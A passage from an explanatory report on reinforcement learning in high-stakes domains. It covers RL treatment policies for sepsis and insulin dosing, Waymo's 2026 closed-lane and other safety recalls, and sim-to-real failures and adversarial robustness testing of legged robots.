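Doctors seldom followed the rule. It would have started vasopressin in 8,884 of the 10,217 patients, but only 3,186 received the drug, so at least 5,698 patients did not get a treatment the rule recommended. Among 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338, or 14 percent, received it in the recommended hour. This means that at most about 4 percent of the patients the rule would have treated received vasopressin exactly as recommended. The 31-point advantage estimated by importance sampling may depend heavily on this small and unusual group.

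The odds ratio uses more data because it compares single hours instead of whole hospital stays, but an hour in which neither the doctor nor the rule starts vasopressin also counts as a match. The figure of 0.81 therefore does not compare a hospital that treats 87 percent of patients with one that treats 31 percent.

The model also had only one treatment to choose from, like the policy that intubated too often. Its vasopressin recommendations could partly reflect a need for more care of any kind. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that earlier vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could itself improve survival.

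They ran several checks for confounding. One was the *E-value*, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and death to explain the whole result. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here that is √0.81 = 0.9, and its inverse, RR, is 1.11:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

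An unrecorded variable could therefore account for the entire association if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 could make the association statistically non-significant. The records did not include the source of infection or how long doctors took to control it, and either could plausibly have an effect of that size.

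The researchers ran two other checks for associations that should not exist. The first tested whether following the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and the second tested whether starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock appeared to change mortality. Neither found a significant association. The second result is more reassuring because it suggests that the analysis does not make every early-treatment rule look beneficial. The first test could not detect hidden differences in how ill patients were, because severity of illness does not affect whether a death falls in an odd or even hour.

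The main result was also sensitive to the model's design. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio changed to 0.91 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.11). At hourly steps, the lower discount factor reduces the weight given to an outcome two days later from 62 percent to 9 percent. The association was not statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for all parts of the reward. When the researchers added hospital and intensive-care-unit features, the odds ratio in the Pennsylvania data was 0.87 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.01).

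OVISS therefore gives a reason to test earlier vasopressin but not to adopt the rule. Kalimouttou's team also concludes that randomised trials are needed before bedside use.

### Insulin dosing reaches patients

Dosing insulin is an easier problem for RL than treating sepsis. Glucose responds within hours and nurses measure it several times a day, so the policy receives feedback on each dose rather than only on whether the patient survives.

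Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, developed a system called RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its patient model predicts how glucose will respond to treatment. The policy is trained on this model and also to imitate doctors' doses, which helps keep its own doses within a reasonable range. The imitation is important because the patient model's predictions were wrong by 2.1 mmol/L on average in internal tests, and the target range is only 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. A patient with a predicted level of 5.5 mmol/L could easily be below that range.

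The researchers first compared RL-DITR's insulin doses with those chosen by doctors, using an expert panel's doses for 40 patients as the reference. On average, RL-DITR differed from the panel by 1.18 units, junior doctors by 1.46 and senior doctors by 0.95.

In the trial that followed, 16 patients received five days of treatment guided by the system, and physicians adopted 90.2 percent of its recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L on the first day to 8.6 on the last, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 percent. Time below the range hardly changed, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose). With only 16 patients, however, the true rate of severe hypoglycaemia could be as high as 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The trial also had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from hospital meals and close monitoring.

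### A randomised trial, but perhaps not of RL

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of an insulin-dosing system, iNCDSS, with 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals. The system recommended doses for 75 patients, and senior endocrinologists set the doses for the other 74. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4 percent of the time in the system's group and 73.6 percent in the doctors' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided in advance to count the system as no worse than the doctors if the interval excluded a deficit of 6 points. The result met that standard but did not show that the system was better.

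It is unclear whether iNCDSS uses RL. Ying and colleagues describe it as machine learning and do not call it RL. For its development, they cite a 2023 proof-of-concept study that mentions only artificial intelligence in its title, and this is not the paper on RL-DITR. Several researchers worked on both systems, but that does not show that the two use the same algorithm. The trial is good evidence for computer-assisted insulin dosing, but it may not be evidence for RL.

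Doctors reviewed the recommendations on their morning rounds and accepted 752 of 760. The results therefore mostly reflect the system's own doses. But the eight rejected recommendations may have been the most dangerous, so the trial cannot show how safe the system would be without review.

The trial lasted five days and excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections, or surgery during their stay. It also did not cover patients on corticosteroids or those whose glucose had risen because of acute illness, which makes dosing harder. No one in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but with 75 patients assigned to the system, the true rate could still be up to about 4 percent over five days.

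Few other trials fill these gaps. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to 24 July 2026 for *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* and found seven randomised trials, including this one, all published between 2020 and 2025. In one of the others, a neural network controlled six adults' insulin for a week without requiring them to announce meals. That network closely reproduces the doses of a conventional control algorithm, so its results are weak evidence about policies learned by RL.

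Most of the evidence on AI-guided fluids for sepsis is retrospective, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, published in September 2026, reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

### When a policy moves to another hospital

GLUCOSE, an insulin policy for the first day after heart surgery, shows how performance can fall on new patients. Desman, Hong and colleagues trained it offline on data from 5,228 patients at a Boston hospital (*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, 2025). They used conservative Q-learning and had the model estimate the range of possible outcomes as well as the average, so that rare episodes of low glucose would carry more weight. They have not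 yet tried it on patients.

In 920 other patients from the same hospital, the estimated return was 0.0 for GLUCOSE and −1.29 for the doctors. In 649 patients from a database covering many US hospitals, it was −0.63 for GLUCOSE and −1.02 for the doctors. The estimated advantage fell from 1.29 to 0.39, a drop of 70 percent. Differences between hospitals may not explain the whole drop. Desman and colleagues trained 200 versions and selected the one that performed best on the 920 test patients, so luck probably raised its score on those patients.

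The external test also left out 4,838 patients whose drug records were unclear, more than seven times as many as it included. Desman's team checked that GLUCOSE would recommend similar doses for most of them, which shows that its advice was consistent. But they could not estimate whether the advice was good without reliable records of the insulin given.

For both GLUCOSE and RL-DITR, patients had the best glucose control when their doctors' doses were close to those the system recommended. This is weak evidence, since random dosing policies produced a similar pattern in the sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues studied.

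Treatment habits can differ widely between hospitals. In the OVISS data, the Pennsylvania doctors typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.6 µg/kg/min and the California doctors at 0.14. A rule trained in California may therefore be based on few patients like those in Pennsylvania who were on high doses of norepinephrine alone. Recording habits may differ too. At the onset of shock, 57 percent of the Pennsylvania patients were recorded as being on a ventilator but only 1 percent of the Boston patients, a gap that seems too wide to reflect differences in treatment alone.

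### Changed practice and missing measurements

Practice also changes over time within one hospital. The AI Clinician learned from patients treated between 2001 and 2012, so its data reflect the practice of that period. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) tested a newer sepsis policy on data from a different period. The policy's estimated value dropped slightly but stayed above that of the doctors. The policy agreed with doctors less often when patients were severely ill, which is when a wrong recommendation would do the most harm.

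Gaps in medical records are rarely random. Doctors order a lactate test partly because a patient looks unwell, so a missing test can suggest that the patient seemed stable. If a hospital starts testing everyone, a policy that has learned this association will misread the new data, even though the patients have not changed. OVISS filled gaps with the last recorded value, a common approach that can make an old measurement look current.

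A different error arises when a dose is missing from the records. Liu and colleagues point out that the algorithm then attributes the patient's outcome to a lower level of treatment than the patient received. Some information cannot be recorded electronically. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath. A system might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much.

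### How long is one step?

The length of a time step can change the policy an algorithm learns. In a four-hour block, a patient's blood pressure might fall, then recover after doctors give a vasopressor. The block's average hides the fall and mixes readings from before and after the drug. Most sepsis studies have nevertheless followed the AI Clinician in using four-hour steps. Lu and colleagues found in 2021 that one-hour steps substantially altered the learned policy.

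Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays. In one version of their method, policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall and gave the most stable results. When tested on hourly data, the one-hour policy had an estimated survival rate of 95.8 percent (confidence interval 93.5 to 97.9), but that interval includes the doctors' rate of 94.1 percent.

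Shorter steps also make a policy harder to evaluate, because they add decisions. Out of roughly 2,750 test patients, the effective sample size was only 48 for the one-hour policy tested on hourly data, compared with 306 for the eight-hour policy tested on eight-hour data. A policy that can respond within the hour may suit a patient in shock better, but old records provide much less evidence about whether it is safe.

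## How have self-driving cars failed in unfamiliar road conditions?

Cars controlled by policies trained partly by RL already carry passengers without a human driver. In 2026, robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. One car drove on after detecting floodwater ahead, and others kept passing stopped school buses after a software update that should have prevented it. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. By Waymo's own figures, however, its fleet has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

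### Where RL sits in the system

Waymo builds three programs from one large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data, and the Critic grades the driving. The first versions of these programs are too big to run in a car, so smaller networks learn to reproduce their outputs, which is called *distillation*.

Waymo trains its driving system, the Waymo Driver, with reinforcement learning in a simulator. Waymo explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that the simulated traffic has to react to the Driver, because replayed traffic would continue the same way whether the Driver braked or swerved.

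A second training loop uses records of driverless trips. The Critic searches them for poor driving, Waymo generates a better alternative for each event, and the Driver trains on these alternatives. Like DAgger, this loop supplies corrections for situations that the policy itself got into. But it can correct only the mistakes that the Critic or a person detects.

In the car, a separate *validation layer* checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop" for when a path would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo also describes the layer as AI-based and mentions RL among its techniques, so relying on it requires evidence of how it behaves in unfamiliar conditions too.

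Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but also says the Foundation Model's structured outputs, such as objects and road layout, make safety checks in the car possible. If the Driver and the validation layer both use a description of the road that wrongly shows a closed lane as open, both can accept a path into it. The Critic comes from the same Foundation Model, so it could miss the same mistake afterwards. Training each program for its own role makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out, and Waymo does not explain in either account how much the programs have in common.

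Research gives developers good reason to go beyond imitating human drivers, but also to be cautious. In tests by Da Col and colleagues, learning from an RL-trained expert raised the driving scores of both VaVAM and TransFuser. However, at-fault collisions became rarer for VaVAM and more than twice as common for TransFuser, a difference that a developer tracking only the overall score would have missed.

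### Into the work zones

The most detailed public account of the freeway failures is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in June and amended on 2 July. On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. Road crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have marked them on the cars' maps.

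Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to review the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures and response to them.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The Washington Times (2026) reported that at least one had a passenger, who said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes. On 8 June, the company's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, all capable of driverless freeway travel.

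In the recall report, Waymo attributes the behaviour to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Waymo's new software improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one. The speed reduction and remote help are useful only once a car is in, or nearly in, a closed area, so the remedy did not rely on keeping every car out.

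Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update. The return to freeways was gradual. On 29 July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as beginning.

### The autumn incursions

The cars still entered closed lanes after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

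On 5 November, three self-driving cars entered a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. The car briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

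California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit on 11 November. It called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department reached this conclusion even after considering the corrective measures already in place.

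Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continue, as do freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall related to closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and includes both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. By 30 November the company had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

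It is hard to tell whether the June software helped. The spring report lists 13 events over 38 days, and the autumn documents list 11 over 40 days. The rate per mile fell by more than half if the cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn, but rose by about two-thirds if they drove half as many. A fair comparison would also count the closures the cars passed correctly in each period.

### Floodwater, school buses and hand signals

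Other recalls concern hazards that the cars had detected or begun to respond to. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove on.

Waymo immediately narrowed the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the cars may drive. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places in which a fast road might flood. All 3,791 affected systems received these restrictions the same day, but Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. Such restrictions depend on predicting where the hazard will be, so they would not help if a burst water main flooded a road on a dry day.

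The school-bus fault also occurred after the cars had begun to respond correctly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo also mentions there that its cars have features to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, so a conflict between two rules may have contributed.

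Investigators documented Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, though Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

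The update may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of the incidents counted came after it. Suppose the cars drove 10 million miles near school routes before the update and 40 million after it, and the update halved the rate from two violations per million miles to one. There would be 20 violations before the update and 40 after it, so two-thirds would come after it despite the lower rate. Waymo also says it has had no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Still, some cars passed stopped buses with the new software installed, so the update was at best a partial fix.

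A second recall on 19 November concerned how cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view, Reuters reports in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The car may have lost track of a command that still applied. In RL terms, the state should include an officer's last signal even when the officer is out of sight. Waymo had completed a software update for this fault on 6 November.

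### Recognising a hazard and ranking it

The flood and the Phoenix closures call for different remedies. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs, so better perception or better maps might have kept them out. The car at the flooded road had the relevant information but made a poor choice, so more sensor data might not have helped.

The Bay Area failures may have resulted from a combination of what the cars recognized and what they prioritized. In a hypothetical case, a truck brakes suddenly in front of a car. The car can brake in its own lane, with a 5 percent chance of a collision, or swerve between cones into an empty, closed lane, with a 1 percent chance. It loses 100 points for a collision and 20 for entering a closed lane.

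If the car estimates a 100 percent probability that the lane is closed, the expected penalty is 5 points for braking and 1 + 20 = 21 for swerving, so it brakes. If it estimates only 10 percent, the expected penalty for swerving falls to 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, so it swerves. It would also swerve with an estimate of 100 percent if the designers had set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 3 points instead of 20, because 1 + 3 is less than 5. Someone watching from outside the car could not tell which of the two faults caused the swerve.

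A higher penalty keeps the car out of more closed lanes, but it can also stop the car from swerving when that would be safer. At 200 points, even a 3 percent suspicion that the lane is closed would keep the car behind the truck, because swerving would carry an expected penalty of 1 + 0.03 × 200 = 7 points. In 97 of 100 such cases, the lane would be open and swerving would be safer. Better recognition reduces this conflict, whereas changing the penalty only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Waymo does not describe how its Driver weighs hazards, and it may not use a single score.

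The example also suggests how a path into a work zone could pass a safety check. An empty stretch of lane poses no immediate risk of collision, even if there are workers a few hundred metres further on, and driving into it exceeds no physical limit. Doing so does break a traffic law, but a program can apply that law only if it has identified the lane as closed.

### What the filings leave open

This evidence does not show that RL caused the failures. In its recall reports on construction zones and flooding, Waymo left the cause field blank and named only the complete driving system as the component involved. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the construction-zone recall lists the component as self-driving software.

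The fault could therefore lie in perception, the maps, the learned Driver, a priority that an engineer set by hand, or the validation layer. If it lies in the Driver, the cause could be the training data, the reward or the distillation step. The recalls concern a complete system that includes RL, so they do not show whether a system trained without RL would have done better.

The remedies are also harder to judge without knowing the cause. A few hundred new training examples might be enough if the cars entered closed lanes because they misread one arrangement of cones. But if the reward gave too little weight to closures in general, the same fault could recur wherever a closed lane appears to offer a convenient route. An outsider who reads only that the software now recognises construction zones better cannot tell which problem Waymo has addressed.

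The problem may be broad, since failures continued after each fix. The measures after the Phoenix events concerned awareness of closures, but a month later cars in the Bay Area drove between cones. The June software covered recognition, priorities and speed, but the cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. Work zones may differ so much that each fix covers only some of them, though it is also possible that Waymo had not found the main cause.

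Years of earlier testing had also not exposed the fault, or had not led Waymo to fix it. Paoletto reports that Waymo's cars drove on California freeways for years before the company began offering public rides there in November 2025. Waymo argues that fully driverless operation reveals situations that simulation and human supervision can hide. If so, some faults will first appear on public roads, with passengers on board and road workers nearby.

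### Many cars, one policy

Twelve of the 13 events in the spring happened on two days, 19 April and 18 May. In November, three cars entered the closure near Burlingame on one day, and Waymo recorded three more incidents four days later. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same scene. Human drivers also misread road works, but they differ in experience and attention, so most will get through a confusing set of cones.

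One software update can correct the whole fleet within days, but a faulty update spreads just as fast. Until a correction arrives, one car after another can drive into the same badly marked road closure.

Shared software also affects how much evidence a safe trip provides. If 50 cars each correctly pass a different, randomly sampled closure, the share of closures that would mislead the policy is below about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If all 50 pass the same closure, they provide strong evidence about that closure but almost none about others. Total mileage does not reflect this difference, because a fleet can add millions of miles on familiar roads without meeting a new kind of work zone.

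### Safer on average, without a guarantee

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these incidents alone suggest. The company reports that, over more than 100 million driverless miles, its cars have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company has since claimed reductions of 95 percent in serious crashes and 82 percent in crashes that cause any injury.

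These figures come from the company and depend on a fair comparison with human drivers. A moderate error in that comparison would not reverse the result. For example, if Waymo had overestimated the human crash rate by a factor of two, a 95 percent reduction would shrink to 90 percent. Federal agencies are investigating a serious collision in January, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

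A low average crash rate is compatible with a very high rate in rare conditions. Set the human rate of serious crashes at 1 per unit of distance in all conditions, and suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a closed lane. If the fleet's rate is 0.04 on the other miles and 100 near closed lanes, its overall rate is

0.9999 × 0.04 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.05

The fleet would have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers while being 100 times as dangerous near closed lanes. The average sets only a loose upper limit on the crash rate there. If every serious crash happened near a closed lane, the rate there would be 0.05/0.0001, or 500 times the human rate. Nothing in the recall reports suggests that the real figure is anywhere near this high, but the average alone is not enough to rule it out.

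The incursions also do not appear in a crash record unless someone is hurt or something is hit. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents. If those incidents were independent, the chance of a collision each time a car enters a closed lane could still be as high as 24 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They were probably not independent, which makes the evidence weaker. All 11 incidents would violate a safety specification that forbids entering an active work zone, but none would violate one that forbids only collisions.

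How well the average applies to freeways is also uncertain. Waymo had offered public freeway rides for about a year, in five areas, and had interrupted them at least once, so most of its driverless miles probably come from ordinary streets, where speeds are lower and a stopped car is less of a hazard. A strong record on those streets gives some reason to expect good driving elsewhere, because the cars use the same sensors and software, but much less evidence about how a car at freeway speed responds to a lane closure ahead.

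The same record can support an argument against the ban. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human-driven cars on freeways as they appear to be overall, every passenger who switches to a human-driven car faces a higher risk, and total injuries could rise. Testing that argument would require a crash rate for driverless freeway travel, based on enough miles to be informative. An average over everyone would still not show how the risk differs between groups. Passengers might have fewer ordinary crashes while road workers face a new danger from cars that drive between the cones.

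Potter reports that before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 passes without entering a closure to show with 95 percent confidence that its software would enter fewer than one in 1,000. Each pass would have to involve a different closure, the closures would have to represent those the cars will encounter, and the software version would have to stay the same throughout.

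## How do learned robot controllers fail outside the laboratory?

Robot controllers trained in simulation can fail when friction, contact, delays or sensor errors differ from those in training. Researchers have also deliberately searched for small disturbances that topple walking robots, and found some that random tests missed. They have documented these failures mostly in laboratories and on test courses, where they count falls, broken objects and unfinished tasks. These counts provide little evidence about injuries to people.

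### What the simulator gets wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulator and the real world, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well a policy does in each. A policy that succeeds 95 percent of the time in simulation and 70 percent on the robot has a performance gap of 25 percentage points. Such a gap can arise when a policy relies on a simulator's errors, like the car that learned to brake late because its simulated brakes were too strong.

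Contact is especially hard to simulate. Real materials deform, friction changes with speed, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators usually save computing time by treating objects as rigid and simplifying the contact between them. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots that handle objects, notes that accurate modelling and calibration can often reduce errors in a robot's geometry, but errors in friction, contact and motor delay are harder to eliminate.

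*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes an error in simulated friction. OmniReset, an earlier system for training robot arms, gave the gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100. At that value, two pads could hold a one-kilogram object by each pressing with 0.05 newtons, the weight of a 5-gram coin. With a coefficient of 0.5, each would need to press with 9.8 newtons. The simulator also used the higher of the two surfaces' coefficients, so making the object more slippery would have made no difference. As a result, physically implausible grasps succeeded in simulation. Lowering the friction removed these grasps, but in early experiments, policies trained from scratch at low friction failed to learn. The researchers settled on a coefficient of 2.

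Many simulators model motors as responding instantly, but real motors lag, and filters in their electronics can alter the command. If a robot walks at 1 metre per second and a leg reacts 50 milliseconds late, the body is 5 centimetres further forward when the leg moves than it would be in simulation. A low battery also reduces the available torque.

Simulated sensors often have independent random noise, but real sensor errors can persist from one reading to the next. Averaging 100 readings with independent errors of about 3 degrees reduces the typical error to about 0.3 degrees. If the sensor is off by 3 degrees in the same direction every time, the average is also off by 3 degrees.

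A policy can also learn movements that only a simulated body can withstand. When *LoComposition* (2026) removed the operating limits from a four-legged robot's training, the policy exploited the simulator's dynamics and crossed terrain with motions that would be unacceptable on the real robot.

### Training across many simulated worlds

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which trains one policy across many variants of the simulator. Each variant has its own friction, masses, motor delays, sensor noise and other properties, together written ξ, drawn from ranges that engineers choose. Training maximises the average return over these variants:

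average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

Here J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in variant ξ. Engineers don't need to know the real friction exactly, as long as the policy works across the whole range. Aljalbout and colleagues count four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing among the technique's successes.

This robustness extends only to what the engineers varied. If the friction coefficient ranges from 0.4 to 1.0 in training, the training does not cover a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2. Randomisation also cannot add physics that the simulator lacks, so varying the mass and friction of rigid boxes does not simulate a soft bag. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of grasping with robot hands, warns that a policy trained this way may still encounter unfamiliar materials, shapes, masses and friction.

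Training a policy on a wider range of conditions can make the robot move more slowly than it needs to. For example, a policy that must walk on both ice and carpet, but cannot detect which is underfoot, may take small, slow steps on both. Some methods reduce this problem by estimating the current conditions while the robot moves and adjusting its actions to suit.

A controller can still fail in rare cases within the range of conditions chosen for training. Suppose a robot falls only if ten pushes in a row each come from the worst quarter of directions. Ten random pushes would all do so about once in a million attempts, so this sequence would seldom occur in training or testing.

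### Searching for the push that topples a robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for such sequences with an *adversary*, a second policy trained with RL to make the robot fall. They first tested a simple controller that walked a simulated robot over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary, with the same limit of 100 newtons in each direction, toppled the robot every time. By the rule of three, the random tests support a failure rate below 0.3 percent, but only for random pushes.

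People were not much better than random tests at finding the weakness. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes with a joystick, and only three made the robot fall.

The team then attacked a much stronger controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal, which had helped win an underground robotics competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The adversary could send misleading movement commands, shift the robot's estimate of its own tilt by up to 3 degrees, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. No single kind of attack worked within these limits, but any two together did.

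On the real robot, the researchers used only the misleading commands and the tilt errors. The robot lost its balance on flat ground when the errors reached 3 degrees but stayed up when they were no larger than 2 degrees. Errors of this size are realistic, because the robot's tilt estimates were sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees during an ordinary indoor walk. The experiment does not show how often such errors would occur in a harmful sequence.

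Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller in simulation, with the adversary replacing random disturbances 5 percent of the time. New adversaries could not topple the robot in simulation or in the real world, even with tilt errors of 5 degrees. The retrained controller also kept the robot balanced on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original had failed. Retraining hardly changed the joint torques or how accurately the robot followed commands.

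Retraining a controller against one attack can leave it vulnerable to others. In a smaller experiment, the researchers let an adversary push the simple controller towards only one side, then retrained the controller against those pushes. A new adversary toppled it by pushing towards the other side. Each search for an attack also tends to settle on one method, so other attacks might work even when a search fails.

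### What newer searches found

Later work extended these searches to humanoid robots. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared random and targeted disturbances of the same kinds and maximum sizes. In simulation, policies trained with domain randomisation succeeded 94.4 percent of the time under random disturbances and 0 percent under targeted ones, so randomising over the right range had not protected them against the worst sequences within it. Policies trained against an adversary succeeded 95.7 percent of the time under targeted disturbances.

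Training penalised the adversary for each intervention, so it learned to attack when the robot was vulnerable, such as during the first step from flat ground onto stairs. Constant attacks were less useful for training because they made the policy too cautious. When those attacks were strong, this caution made the policy perform worse in undisturbed conditions than one trained with ordinary randomisation.

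Training against the selective adversary raised a real Unitree G1 humanoid's successful stair crossings from 9 to 17 out of 20 and its slope crossings from 11 to 18. With three failures in 20 attempts on stairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is 3 to 38 percent.

Searches for failures can also vary the terrain. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) described simulated terrain with 64 adjustable numbers and searched for shapes that made a controller fail in different ways. They found 930 terrains for the two-legged robot Cassie. On one, a narrow platform of a particular width, the robot consistently veered to one side. Tests on ordinary stairs and slopes could easily miss this fault.

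They then retrained the controllers for Cassie and ANYmal on a mixture of hand-made and generated terrain. On generated terrain held back from training, Cassie avoided hitting the ground with its body in 95.7 percent of attempts, compared with 74.3 percent after further training on hand-made terrain alone. For ANYmal, the figures were 91.4 and 59.8 percent. The held-back terrain came from the same search as the training terrain, so this was an easier test than a new kind of terrain would be. Cassie also improved on separate random terrain, but the search did not vary friction or stiffness.

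Simulation can show faults that the real robot does not have and miss faults that it does. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, therefore use many easy-to-run simulated tests to choose a few that are harder to run, then use the results to correct their predictions. In a search limited to 30 of the harder-to-run tests on a four-legged Unitree Go2, about 60 percent revealed failures and 20 percent revealed severe ones. A competing method found failures in about 50 percent but no severe ones. These figures come from only two repetitions. The paper's method also deliberately picks dangerous cases, so its results do not estimate how often the robot would fail in ordinary use.

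A controller that passes a fixed list of stress tests can still fail outside the laboratory. *SafeMind* (2026), which uses barrier functions to keep a four-legged robot in safe states, reports no failures in 200 runs with a sudden loss of friction. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent under those conditions, and it does not cover disturbances that weren't tested.

### Learning on the robot itself

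Training on hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but the robot can break things while it learns, and unlearning can make a pre-trained policy worse at first. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that made such training practical for many tasks. An operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations. While the robot practises, the operator can take over with a joystick-like device, and the policy learns from these corrections. Robot arms learned tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard and fitting a timing belt, with near-perfect success on almost all tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

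Newer methods have learned harder tasks. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that its method succeeded at one assembly task 62.5 percent of the time after 122 minutes, compared with 10 percent for HIL-SERL after 140 minutes. *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains corrections to a pre-trained policy, succeeded at least 88 percent of the time on each of its five tasks, including two cable tasks that HIL-SERL did not solve.

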